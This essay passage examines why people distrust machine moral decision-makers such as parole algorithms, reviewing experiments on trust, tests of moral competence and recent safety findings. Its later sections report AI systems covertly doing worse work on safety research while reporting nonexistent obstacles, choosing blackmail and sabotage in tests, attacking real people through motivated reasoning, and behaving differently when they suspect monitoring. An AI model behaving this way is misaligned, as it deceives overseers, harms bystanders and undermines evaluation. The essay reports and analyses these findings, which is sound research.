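### Making a machine seem to feel

A better test is to change how much feeling people see in a machine and see whether they object less. Bigman and Gray did this with 240 participants, who listened to a recording of the computer that would decide about Jason's operation. In one version the computer had an expressionless voice and described itself as having no emotions, and in the other it had an expressive voice and said it could feel.

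The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95 but did not reduce the objection. Permissibility was 2.43 with the expressive voice and 2.29 with the flat one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bigman and Gray suspect that two effects cancelled each other out. Participants who saw more mind in the computer tended to approve of it more, but the emotional voice may also have made people uneasy, as robots sometimes do when they seem almost human. This explanation comes from another mediation analysis, so it has the same weakness as before. A simpler explanation is that participants did not believe the computer, since a score of 1.95 is still low. The experiment cannot show what people would think of a machine they were convinced could feel.

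Perceived feeling does affect what people think of human decision-makers. In a further study, 485 people read about a Colonel Jones who had to decide on a drone strike. Permissibility was rated 3.24 when the story gave him a high capacity for feeling and 2.76 when it gave him a low one. His capacity for thinking made a similar difference. The descriptions were randomly assigned, so they caused these differences. But the result may not carry over to machines, because readers may think something is wrong with an officer who feels very little, and people don't think that about a computer that feels nothing.

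Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, analyzed answers from 625 British participants who read about Alice. She was either a human or one of four machines, each with a different combination of high or low agency and high or low experience. Participants then judged nine incidents. In one, Alice causes a head-on collision by making a mistake while directing traffic.

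Participants rated how wrong, harmful and intentional each act was. Zhang and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated how wrongness (*W*) depended on harm (*H*) and intention (*I*):

- for a human, *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*
- for a machine with low agency, *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I*
- for a machine with high agency, *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*

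For a terrible accident that nobody intended (*H* = 1, *I* = 0), the predicted wrongness is about 0.37 for a human, 0.41 for a machine with high agency, and 0.58 for a machine with low agency. People make allowances for a human who meant no harm, but judge a machine with low agency more by the result.

Describing the machine as able to feel had no such consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues kept only the terms in these equations that were statistically significant in two versions of the analysis. This removed every term for perceived experience, so a small effect could still exist. They also measured how wrong people thought an act was, not whether people would let the machine decide. Still, two experiments have now made machines seem more able to feel, and this did not reliably make people treat them more like human decision-makers in either one.

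### Advice and expertise

Bigman and Gray found two things that increased acceptance of machines more than an emotional voice did. One was having the machine advise a human who made the decision. When they asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer.

Evidence of skill also weakened the objection. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, only 7% of participants chose the computer. The share was 72% when the computer had a 95% success rate and the doctor still had 75%. A large enough advantage could therefore overcome the objection for most people, but more than a quarter still preferred a doctor who would fail five times as often.

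However, this worked only when participants compared the doctor and the computer directly. In another version, 482 people read about either the doctor or the computer and learned the average success rate for doctors. A 95% success rate did not make the computer significantly more acceptable than a 75% rate. People may find it hard to appreciate a success rate without a specific alternative to compare it with. A parole board that publishes only its machine's accuracy might therefore persuade fewer people than one that also publishes how often its own members are wrong.

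Bigman and Gray asked only about moral decisions, and they acknowledge that people might also object to machines making other kinds. Their participants also had nothing at stake. People whose own parole or child's operation depended on the decision might object more strongly, or care more about the success rate.

### Authenticity

Arthur Jago's research suggests that people also object because algorithms seem to lack moral authenticity. Carroll and O’Connor report in *Comment on “Algorithms and Authenticity” by Arthur S. Jago* that people in his 2019 study thought algorithms less authentic than humans, mainly for this reason. Moral authenticity means acting on one's own values, which is close to making and owning a choice. Jago distinguished it from type authenticity, which means being a true example of a category, as a restaurant might be authentically Thai. People did not mind algorithms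 doing analytical work, but were less happy with them doing work they thought called for moral values.

Carroll and O'Connor found the results compelling but noted that Jago measured each kind of authenticity with only two questions, which he had written for the purpose. They also wondered whether the results were specific to algorithms or applied to anything that does not seem human.

One way to test this is to give a machine human characteristics. Jago, Carroll and Lin (2022), in *Generating authenticity in automated work*, compared this with telling people about the humans behind the machine. Across five studies, stories about a machine's human origins made its work seem more authentic, while simple human-like features had much less effect. Just prompting people to think about who had made the machine also helped. People who saw its work as more authentic were more willing to support it.

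This may help explain why giving Jason's computer an emotional voice had so little effect. It also fits Ryan's claim that people who say they trust a machine really trust its makers. But a company could tell a true and moving story about the engineers who built a parole machine even if the machine's estimates were poor.

### Freedom to depart from a rule

People might also prefer humans because they can make exceptions. Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz (2022), in *People Prefer Moral Discretion to Algorithms*, tested this in a German laboratory with real money. Pairs of workers earned money by moving sliders on a screen to exactly the right position. The computer doubled the earnings of one worker in each pair, chosen at random, and a rule then divided the pair's total between them. The computer had drawn this rule from proposals made beforehand by other participants, the deciders, who had each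 suggested one, such as equal shares or payment by results. The workers did not know which rule it had drawn.

Before starting, workers could pay ten cents to choose who would apply the rule. In the first experiment, they could choose between a computer that had to follow the rule and a person who could switch to a different rule after seeing what the workers had done. Of 60 workers, 33 paid for the person, 11 paid for the computer, and 16 paid for neither.

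In the second experiment, the human decider would lose an entire €10 payment by changing the rule. This made a change unlikely, so workers had little to gain from choosing a human beyond having a human involved. Of 58 workers, 8 paid for the human, 11 paid for the computer, and 39 had no preference. Jauernig and colleagues concluded that people valued the decider's freedom to depart from the rule rather than a human presence for its own sake.

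The low-risk prisoner who begs to stay inside would need a decider with that freedom. It also resembles the discretion that Baier thought trust usually involves. But the experiments were small, and splitting a few euros is minor compared with parole. Jauernig and colleagues also did not offer workers a computer that could make exceptions, so nobody can tell whether the workers wanted any decider with discretion or only a human one. The distinction now matters in practice because a chatbot can depart from a rule when a case seems unusual.

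The workers may also have overestimated how much discretion would help them. Only 4 of the 20 human deciders who could freely change the rule did so, and all 4 switched to the rule they had proposed at the start. They seem to have imposed their original opinions rather than responded to the particular workers.

Some workers may have hoped for mercy. Those who ended up with a free human decider positioned about 19 sliders correctly on average, compared with 28 for those with the computer. The workers with the human decider may have been less able, or may have tried less hard because they expected leniency. A prisoner with a bad record might also prefer a judge to a machine in the hope of mercy, while a victim might prefer the machine.

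### Taking advice from chatbots

These experiments mostly used imaginary computers or simple programs, but many people now use chatbots, which can explain their recommendations and answer objections. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans what mental capacities they thought ChatGPT had and measured how often they took its advice. On average, participants rated it 59 out of 100 for intellectual abilities such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for feelings such as happiness and guilt. When asked directly about conscious experience, 57% said it might have some, though most of them gave it a low score.

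Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task before. Participants who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice more often, by an estimated increase of about three percentage points for every ten points higher they scored its intelligence. Those who thought it more capable of feeling took its advice slightly less often.

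Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people might expect an emotional AI to be biased or unpredictable, but that emotions could count in its favor when it gives advice about something personal, such as a relationship. Their task had factual answers, so they did not test how people would treat advice about whether to forgive someone. They also did not change what participants believed about ChatGPT, so some other difference between participants could explain the results.

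Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of it (a correlation of –0.10). Researchers who only ask people whether they trust a machine could therefore get a poor idea of how people will use it.

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies of moral advice with 2,604 British participants. In the first two, participants read a dilemma, such as the one about smothering the crying baby, and gave their own opinion. They then saw a recommendation with a short justification from either a human expert or an AI.

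Participants trusted the AI less than the human, even though both gave the same advice in the same words. They were also less willing to rely on the AI for other issues and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. The difference was fairly modest. When Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, the standardized effect of having a human adviser on trust was between 0.14 and 0.32, compared with 0.48 to 0.63 for agreement. Participants who agreed with the AI were also less confident that they would agree with it next time than those who agreed with the human.

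People may object partly because they expect machines to sacrifice individuals for the greater good. In the last study, 377 participants read about a masked man who will blow up a building unless an employee kills one colleague. They saw recommendations from four unnamed advisers on three versions of the story, and later guessed which adviser was most likely to be an AI and which was most likely to be human. Almost half (48.5%) thought the AI was the adviser who recommended the killing every time. The most common choice for the human (38.2%) was the adviser who always advised against killing.

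Participants also put the most trust in the adviser who always refused. They even preferred this adviser to one who refused when the killing would save 5 people but recommended it when it would save about 1,000. This seems to conflict with Jauernig and colleagues' finding that workers paid for a decider who could make exceptions. Perhaps people want exceptions that might benefit them but not ones that might get them killed.

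Myers and Everett did not ask participants whether the advisers could feel. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, quotes one participant as saying that a robot adviser "does not know moral correctness" and "only sees the end goal". Other participants would not credit the robot's moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own opinion. These complaints are mostly about what the machine understands. But people do not always know why they object, and Jauernig and colleagues suspect that many objections to algorithms begin as unease, for which people find reasons afterwards.

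A chatbot's tone can also affect what mental abilities people think it has. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, participants in one study generally trusted a warm chatbot more when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency and more capacity for emotion. People may therefore see feeling in a machine partly because they approve of how it reasons. This is another reason to be careful with mediation analyses that treat perceived feeling as the cause of approval.

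### Seeing the advice first

The objection weakens when people can read what a chatbot has written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by philosophy undergraduates and by GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. The participants didn't know which were which, and they thought GPT-4's reasoning was better. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated moral advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as more moral, thoughtful and correct than advice from the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

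Participants in these studies did not know who had written what. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) tested the effect of telling them. The study used 20 dilemmas from the same column and had GPT-4 imitate the columnist's style. In a pilot with 187 participants, including academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, people who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

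The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas, and 72.6% of their choices favored advice from a human expert over advice from an AI. The second group read both pieces of advice, labeled with their sources, and chose the human's advice 53.2% of the time. The third group read both without labels and chose the human's advice 46.3% of the time.

The difference of about 7 percentage points between the last two groups is a good measure of how much the label mattered, because everything else was the same. The fall of about 19 points between the first two groups is harder to interpret, because the first group said whom they would rather get advice from, while the second said which advice was more useful. Someone might find a chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to talk to a person.

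These chatbot studies are all about advice, and most people in 2018 already accepted a computer that advised a doctor. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes proposals to limit the machine's role further, so that an AI adviser would ask questions that help people think for themselves rather than act as a moral authority. People who welcome such an adviser may still not want it to decide who leaves prison. To find out whether chatbots have changed that attitude, researchers would need to repeat the parole study with a chatbot in place of CompNet.

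### Explaining distrust and justifying it

The experiments more consistently support the idea that people doubt a machine's ability to think than the idea that they object to its lack of feeling. People may also object because they expect a machine to follow rules rigidly or sacrifice individuals, or because its work does not seem to express anyone's values. These causes can overlap. Someone who thinks a machine cannot feel may therefore expect it to be rigid, and no experiment described here has separated the two beliefs.

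Surveys can show why people distrust a machine, but not whether they are right, because people would give the same ratings whether or not their objection was sound. Participants who think a machine should not decide on parole because it feels nothing have a good objection if Véliz is right that only a being with feelings can respond to moral reasons, and a much weaker one if Semler is right.

An objection that began as unease about a strange voice is poor evidence against a machine, but its origin is not evidence that the machine is safe. A drop in distrust is not evidence of safety either. Myers and Everett (2026) point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that a more intelligent machine is not necessarily a more moral one, so people who trust a chatbot's moral advice because it seems clever may be relying on the wrong quality.

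People's trust in advice can differ greatly from its reliability, even on questions of fact. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants switched their answers 58% of the time when advice supposedly from ChatGPT contradicted them. The advice and their first answers were each correct about 62% of the time, so switching left their accuracy almost unchanged.

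## What would show that a machine will act well

If people's trust in a machine is a poor guide to its reliability, a parole board needs better evidence before it uses one. The machine's record is an obvious source, but it covers only past cases, and the board may also face cases unlike any it has seen. A good record may be weaker evidence of how a machine will handle those cases than of how a person would.

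### The argument from similarity

A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour before she is allowed to drive for decades, but no sensible regulator would approve a driverless car after the same short test, even if it drove perfectly. The learner's test probably doesn't include a cow in the road. The examiner still expects her to stop for one, because he is a person too and knows roughly how people behave around large animals.

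Parole is similar. A new judge may never have dealt with a prisoner who begs to stay in prison, but her colleagues can predict that she will take him seriously. She has the same kind of brain as they do, grew up among people, and is afraid of dying. They know from experience that people like this who decide ordinary cases well usually decide strange ones well too. They have no such experience with the machine, which might handle thousands of ordinary cases well by a method that fails in the first strange one.

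Feeling is part of what people share. A judge who would be horrified to learn that a man she sent home was murdered has a reason to be careful even in cases nobody foresaw. But the argument does not depend on feeling alone. An intelligent octopus might feel a great deal, and we still would not trust it to decide parole cases after a month of good decisions. Giving a machine feelings would not make it predictable unless they worked much as ours do.

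Similarity also helps people predict bad conduct. The judge's colleagues know that she may be curt with a prisoner who insults her. They can expect her to act as humans do, which does not always mean acting well.

Language models complicate the argument because they learned from human writing and often respond to strange cases as a person would. An actor who has spent a year with surgeons can sound like one without being able to operate, so the board needs to know how deep the models' resemblance to people goes.

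### What machines allow and people do not

Researchers can test whether a prisoner's race affects a machine's decision by giving it the same file with a different photograph. They can repeat this thousands of times, changing a different fact each time, with no fatigue or memory of earlier versions to affect the results. They could never do this with a human judge, because they cannot erase her memory of the file.

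Engineers can also look inside a language model and record every number in it as it works, whereas nobody can record everything that happens in a judge's brain during a hearing. Engineers can alter some of these numbers too, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with a model's emotion-like patterns. So far, though, researchers can interpret only some of what they find.

Both advantages depend on the machine staying the same. Judges usually change gradually, but a company can update its model overnight, and the old test results then come from a system the board no longer uses.

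### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose researchers give a parole machine 3,000 independent cases and it makes no serious mistakes. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or just under 5%. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For any test without a serious mistake, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

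At a failure rate of 0.1%, a machine would fail about 1,000 times in a million decisions. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot rule out a rate of 0.1% with much more than 95% confidence. To lower that limit to one failure in a million decisions, the researchers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The limit also holds only for cases like the ones in the test. Suppose that one prisoner in 10,000 would be in mortal danger if released, and that the machine always recommends releasing such prisoners. A random sample of 3,000 files has a 74% chance of containing none of them, so the machine would probably pass. In a million decisions, it would wrongly recommend release for about 100 prisoners. Researchers can deliberately add such files to the test, but only after somebody has thought of them.

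The independence of the trials also matters. Thirty files reworded a hundred times each provide fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because a machine that handles one version of a file well will probably handle most of the other versions well.

The same arithmetic applies to a judge, and few judges will ever have 3,000 of their decisions checked. People who trust a judge beyond what her record proves are relying on the argument from similarity. This is often reasonable, but it means much of their confidence comes from what they know about people in general rather than from anything she has done.

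### When every copy fails together

Different judges mostly have different blind spots. Suppose each judge has a 1% chance of having a blind spot for threats to prisoners' safety. If 100 parole boards each have their own judge, on average one board will have this problem. Now suppose all 100 boards use copies of one machine, which has a 1% chance of having the same blind spot. The average is still one board, but the actual number will be either zero or 100.

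If parole boards all use copies of the same chatbot, a prisoner who appeals to another board will meet the same mistake, and an official who compares the boards will see nothing odd. Copies can answer the same question differently because their output is partly random, so a second copy may catch an occasional slip, but it is unlikely to catch an error that the model makes nearly every time. Once someone finds the fault, however, engineers can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with judges.

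Boards could buy machines from different companies, but this helps only if the machines fail in different ways. There is some evidence that they do. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by the MINT research group at the Australian National University, describes a study in which seven language models judged more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 87%. But these models are old, and recent work on more serious misconduct, discussed below, found similar faults in models from several companies.

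Feeling makes little difference here. A hundred copies of one anguished machine would share their blind spots too.

### Moral performance and moral competence

Testing could support conclusions about unseen cases if it showed why a machine gets the tested ones right. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) propose in Nature that researchers test for this. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explains the main distinction in an article by UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations.

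Suppose a parole machine kept the threatened prisoner inside because his file was unusually long. It would perform well in his case without being competent, and it would fail the next threatened man whose file was short. This is why Haas and colleagues think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Language models have read the standard moral dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so a good answer to one may be little more than recall. Haas and colleagues want researchers to write new questions that the models cannot have seen and cannot answer by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships.

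They also want tests that vary the facts. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when a relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. In a parole case, a threat to the prisoner's life should affect the recommendation, but his favorite football team should not.

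Models have often failed by changing their answers when the same question was presented differently. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave different, and sometimes opposite, answers depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. MINT reports a study in which leading models gave consistent answers only 60–80% of the time when researchers presented the same dilemma in different ways. Poor scores can mislead for the same reason. RIET Lab tested whether twelve frontier models could apply a moral principle to a case and found that the answer format and the framing of the task explained a large share of the low scores.

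Moral views also differ between cultures, so testers will not always agree on which facts are relevant. Haas and colleagues do not think a clever test can solve this problem.

Their definition of competence doesn't mention feeling. Véliz would say an unfeeling machine can never meet it, because nothing counts as a reason for such a machine. A board could run the tests without settling that dispute. If the machine's answers tracked the relevant facts across thousands of new cases, the board would have the kind of evidence about unseen cases that we get for people from their similarity to us. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but he allows that future ones might.

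### Noticing what matters

Most tests of moral reasoning don't check whether a model can pick out the few facts that matter, as a parole judge constantly does when reading a thick file. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. Nearly all used cases in which someone had already selected and highlighted the morally relevant facts. Only one gave models a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more.

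In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) gave six language models and members of the public 12 moral cases from published research. The models and people had to identify the relevant features of each case, weigh those features, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. None of the models did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

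For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases from unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than members of the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance dropped the most. Kilov and colleagues estimated that people would prefer its answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The other three models did about as well as the public. The models also reasoned about as well as people did from the features they had identified.

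The researchers chose the best of several human answers for each case, which gave the humans an advantage. They did this in both experiments, so the advantage cannot explain why the models did worse in the second. The judges were members of the public, and they rated professional moral philosophers' answers no higher than anyone else's. Philosophers may give no better answers, or the judges may have missed the difference.

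The failure looks like one of attention. Lack of feeling might well make a machine miss what a sympathetic reader would notice, but it does not explain why some models did better than others. All six presumably felt equally little, and three of them did as well as the public.

*MOREBENCH* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning in more detail. Its 1,000 scenarios include everyday questions, such as whether to eat a friend's unappealing cooking, and choices an AI might face on its own, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. For each scenario, experts in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things that good reasoning should include or avoid, and weighted each from −3 to +3. A language model then checked the reasoning of 14 models, including its own, against these lists for half of the scenarios.

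The models were good at avoiding illegal or harmful recommendations and much worse at explaining how competing considerations relate to one another. They averaged 81% on the first and 48% on the second in the results for each model, although the paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not connect young chess players' heavy reliance on an AI tutor with the risk that they would think less for themselves and so play worse in tournaments. Skill at mathematics, coding or general reasoning did not predict the scores.

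Training a model mainly to avoid harm might produce this pattern of acceptable conclusions and thin reasons. But the benchmark scores the reasoning a model writes out, and for some models researchers could see only a summary of it. Small models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they have to spell out steps that larger models can skip. A low score may therefore reflect brief written reasoning more than poor reasoning.

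Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* concludes that the best systems are now probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. If so, the more pressing question is whether they act on that reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues already thought that models' understanding of morality was far ahead of their behavior.

### A model that quietly did worse work

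In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a report about its model GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles when they used it for AI safety research. One project was stuck for days until the team switched to another model.

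OpenAI tested whether models perform differently on safety research than on research that makes AI more capable. It took programming tasks and changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that the same work looked like one or the other. Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like capabilities research, and about 10% when it looked like safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, performed essentially the same in both cases.

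Astra's written reasoning gives a clue to the cause. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded open refusals, and 4.7 points after it also excluded runs in which the model explicitly decided to withhold help. When OpenAI excluded every run that expressed even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

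Some safety research looks unsavory out of context because it can involve deliberately training another model to misbehave. Astra may have treated such work as dubious but not bad enough to refuse. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. It considers excessive caution the simplest explanation but has not established the cause. The doubts and the poor work occurred together, but something else about those tasks could have caused both.

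The model lacked candor. A lack of moral concern would be a strange explanation for this, because the work was worse where the model expressed more concern. A nurse who objects to a procedure can refuse to assist, and her colleagues will find someone else. If she assists badly and keeps quiet, the patient is worse off than if she had no scruples.

Guilt about misleading colleagues might make a person speak up, although people who disapprove of their orders have long worked slowly or badly on purpose. But a lack of guilt cannot explain why only Astra had the problem, because there is no reason to think that Sol felt more guilt. Training is a more likely explanation. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage when a model learns from scores for its work. OpenAI also found that, in certain tests, one automatic grader scored quiet underperformance higher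 than either an open refusal or a complete job, but OpenAI could not show that this grader was responsible.

### Whether moral training carries over

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to stop models from choosing blackmail, sabotage and similar misconduct in fictional tests. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations much like the tests, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%.

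Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on examples less like the tests, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice but did not have to act. This worked about as well as the best training on test-like cases, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave better results on a separate, automated audit of the model's behavior in other situations, whereas training on test-like cases did not reduce misconduct in such audits.

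Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the later Claude Opus 4.5 both almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail tests, so someone who saw only those results could not have told the models apart. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on cases like those in the tests, which largely explains its result, and in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

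Kutasov and colleagues favor a gap in training as the explanation for the original misconduct. Nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of conversations, but the tests put the model in charge of tools such as email. They think that where training had not prepared the model, it relied on what it had learned from human writing about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, it behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs helped. In another experiment, combining such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

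These versions presumably all felt the same amount, possibly nothing, so a lack of feeling does not explain why their conduct varied so much. That lack could still help explain why the gap in training mattered so much. A child taught not to threaten people face to face does not need separate lessons about threats by email, perhaps partly because she can imagine how the victim would feel. But examples with reasons carried over better than examples without them, which is encouraging. We would expect this if the model had learned something closer to moral competence, though it does not prove that the model understood the reasons.

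### Saying that it is wrong and doing it anyway

A more serious failure occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

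According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. Nobody can do this kind of experiment with a person. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test, but the model attacked no less often. It frequently went ahead even in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people.

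This plainly fails the test of responsiveness to moral reasons, since the relevant fact changed and the conduct did not. It also resembles what Cima and colleagues concluded about psychopaths, that they know right from wrong but do not care. Of the recent findings, this one best fits the idea that an agent without feeling will not be moved by what it knows.

The model often gave bad arguments that its targets were part of a simulation, but it never wrongly argued that simulated people were real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model finish its task. Training that rewards finished tasks could produce this bias. People reason this way too, even though they have feelings. Less capable models from Anthropic did it less often than Mythos 5, although nobody has suggested that those models feel more.

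Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, so a parole board could not count on a second company's machine to object. They recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. A model that will harm people whenever it can persuade itself that they are not real is more dangerous the more easily it can persuade itself.

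### Models that suspect a test

Good behavior in a test is also weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported a test in which an early version of Mythos 5.2, a later model, considered in 96% of cases that its conduct might be under evaluation. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much less informative because the model so often recognized them. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI saw even more signs of this awareness in the next version.

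Suppose a parole machine suspects a test in 96% of its 3,000 clean trials. If it behaves the same whether or not it is suspicious, the 0.1% limit on its failure rate still holds. If suspicion makes it behave better, only the other 120 trials are a guide to ordinary use. They support a limit of about 2.5%, which would allow 25,000 failures in a million decisions.

A model does nothing wrong by saying it suspects a test, and it may be right. But 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

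People may also behave better when they are watched. A judge may be more patient on the day an inspector sits at the back of the room. Guilt may restrain her on other days, and a machine without guilt lacks that restraint. This is a reason to check whether the machine behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, but the lack of guilt does not explain why it suspects a test. A more capable model is better at recognizing an artificial situation, just as an experienced shop assistant is better at spotting a mystery shopper.

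Inspection might fill the gap, since researchers who could follow a model's reasoning would have less need for surprise tests, but for now that reasoning is getting harder to follow. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected. One is the need to reason in writing. As models need to write down less, their written reasoning reveals less about how they reach decisions. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, while the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

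A parole board could avoid some of these problems by running the machine on current files while judges continued to make the decisions. Real files have no clumsily invented details for the machine to notice, and its mistakes would not free or imprison anyone. The board could then examine the cases where the machine and the judge disagreed, without assuming that the judge was right. Such a trial might run for years without a case of a prisoner who begs to stay in prison, so the board would also have to add some invented files written well enough to pass for real.

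## Which decisions should be kept for beings that feel

Suppose a parole machine feels nothing but passes every test the board can devise, and philosophers agree that it is a moral agent. It keeps the threatened prisoner in prison because of the threat, and it can explain why. *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler, 2025) argues that people would sometimes still have a reason to prefer a human decision-maker. A chapter of Semler's doctoral thesis gives the full argument.

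On the opposing view, which Semler calls Indifference, there is never a reason to prefer a conscious moral agent to a non-conscious one as the decision-maker. The view is attractive because a patient has no reason to prefer one of two doctors who are equally good at medicine and at moral judgment. Someone who insists on the human doctor just because she is human seems guilty of speciesism, a prejudice in favor of one's own species.

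### Semler's argument against Indifference

Semler starts with two cases. In the first, Mel's car breaks down, and a mechanic has to decide whether to move Mel up the queue because Mel's cat is sick at home. Semler thinks an artificial mechanic could make this decision, as long as it weighed Mel's claim fairly against those of the other customers. In the second, a commander has to decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on a mission that may kill her. Semler thinks it matters whether this commander is human.

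The explanation relies on two differences between people and unfeeling moral agents. Semler calls one the moral status asymmetry: an unfeeling machine can wrong people but can't be wronged, because it has no welfare or rights. Semler assumes here that only conscious beings have moral status, which some philosophers deny. A tired human surgeon is allowed to go home after a long shift because her own life matters too. An unfeeling machine surgeon would have no interests to weigh against its patients', so it would have to put its patients first even if this destroyed it.

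The other difference is emotional. An unfeeling agent can know that a broken promise will upset someone, and keep the promise for that reason, but it feels no sympathy when deciding and no guilt if it breaks one.

These differences limit the relationships people can have with such a machine. If Ernie finds out that Bert only pretended to love him, he will conclude that they never had the relationship he thought they had. Soldiers and their commander share a sense of being in it together, which a machine could only imitate.

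Whether a machine has feelings also affects how people can hold it responsible. Semler compares the machine to an oil company after a spill. The company can apologize, pay compensation and change its procedures, but people also want someone to feel terrible about what happened. If a commander recklessly sends Eleanor to her death, he should at least have to live with the guilt.

However, the person who feels terrible need not be the one who decided. Semler notes that company executives sometimes take responsibility so that people have an individual to blame. Similarly, the officer who put an artificial commander in charge could grieve for Eleanor. But since he didn't make the decision to send her, he could not regret it as his own.

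Semler gives people a reason to choose the human over the machine, but assumes throughout that both are equally competent. The argument therefore does not show how many extra mistakes people should accept to have a human decide. Eleanor might happily give up some comradeship for a commander who loses half as many soldiers.

### Sentencing and parole

Semler applies the argument to juries, which are supposed to consist of the defendant's peers. An artificial juror would not be a full peer, because it could not take part in blame and forgiveness as people do. It could also never be in the defendant's position. Semler takes this point from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy, people who make certain decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions.

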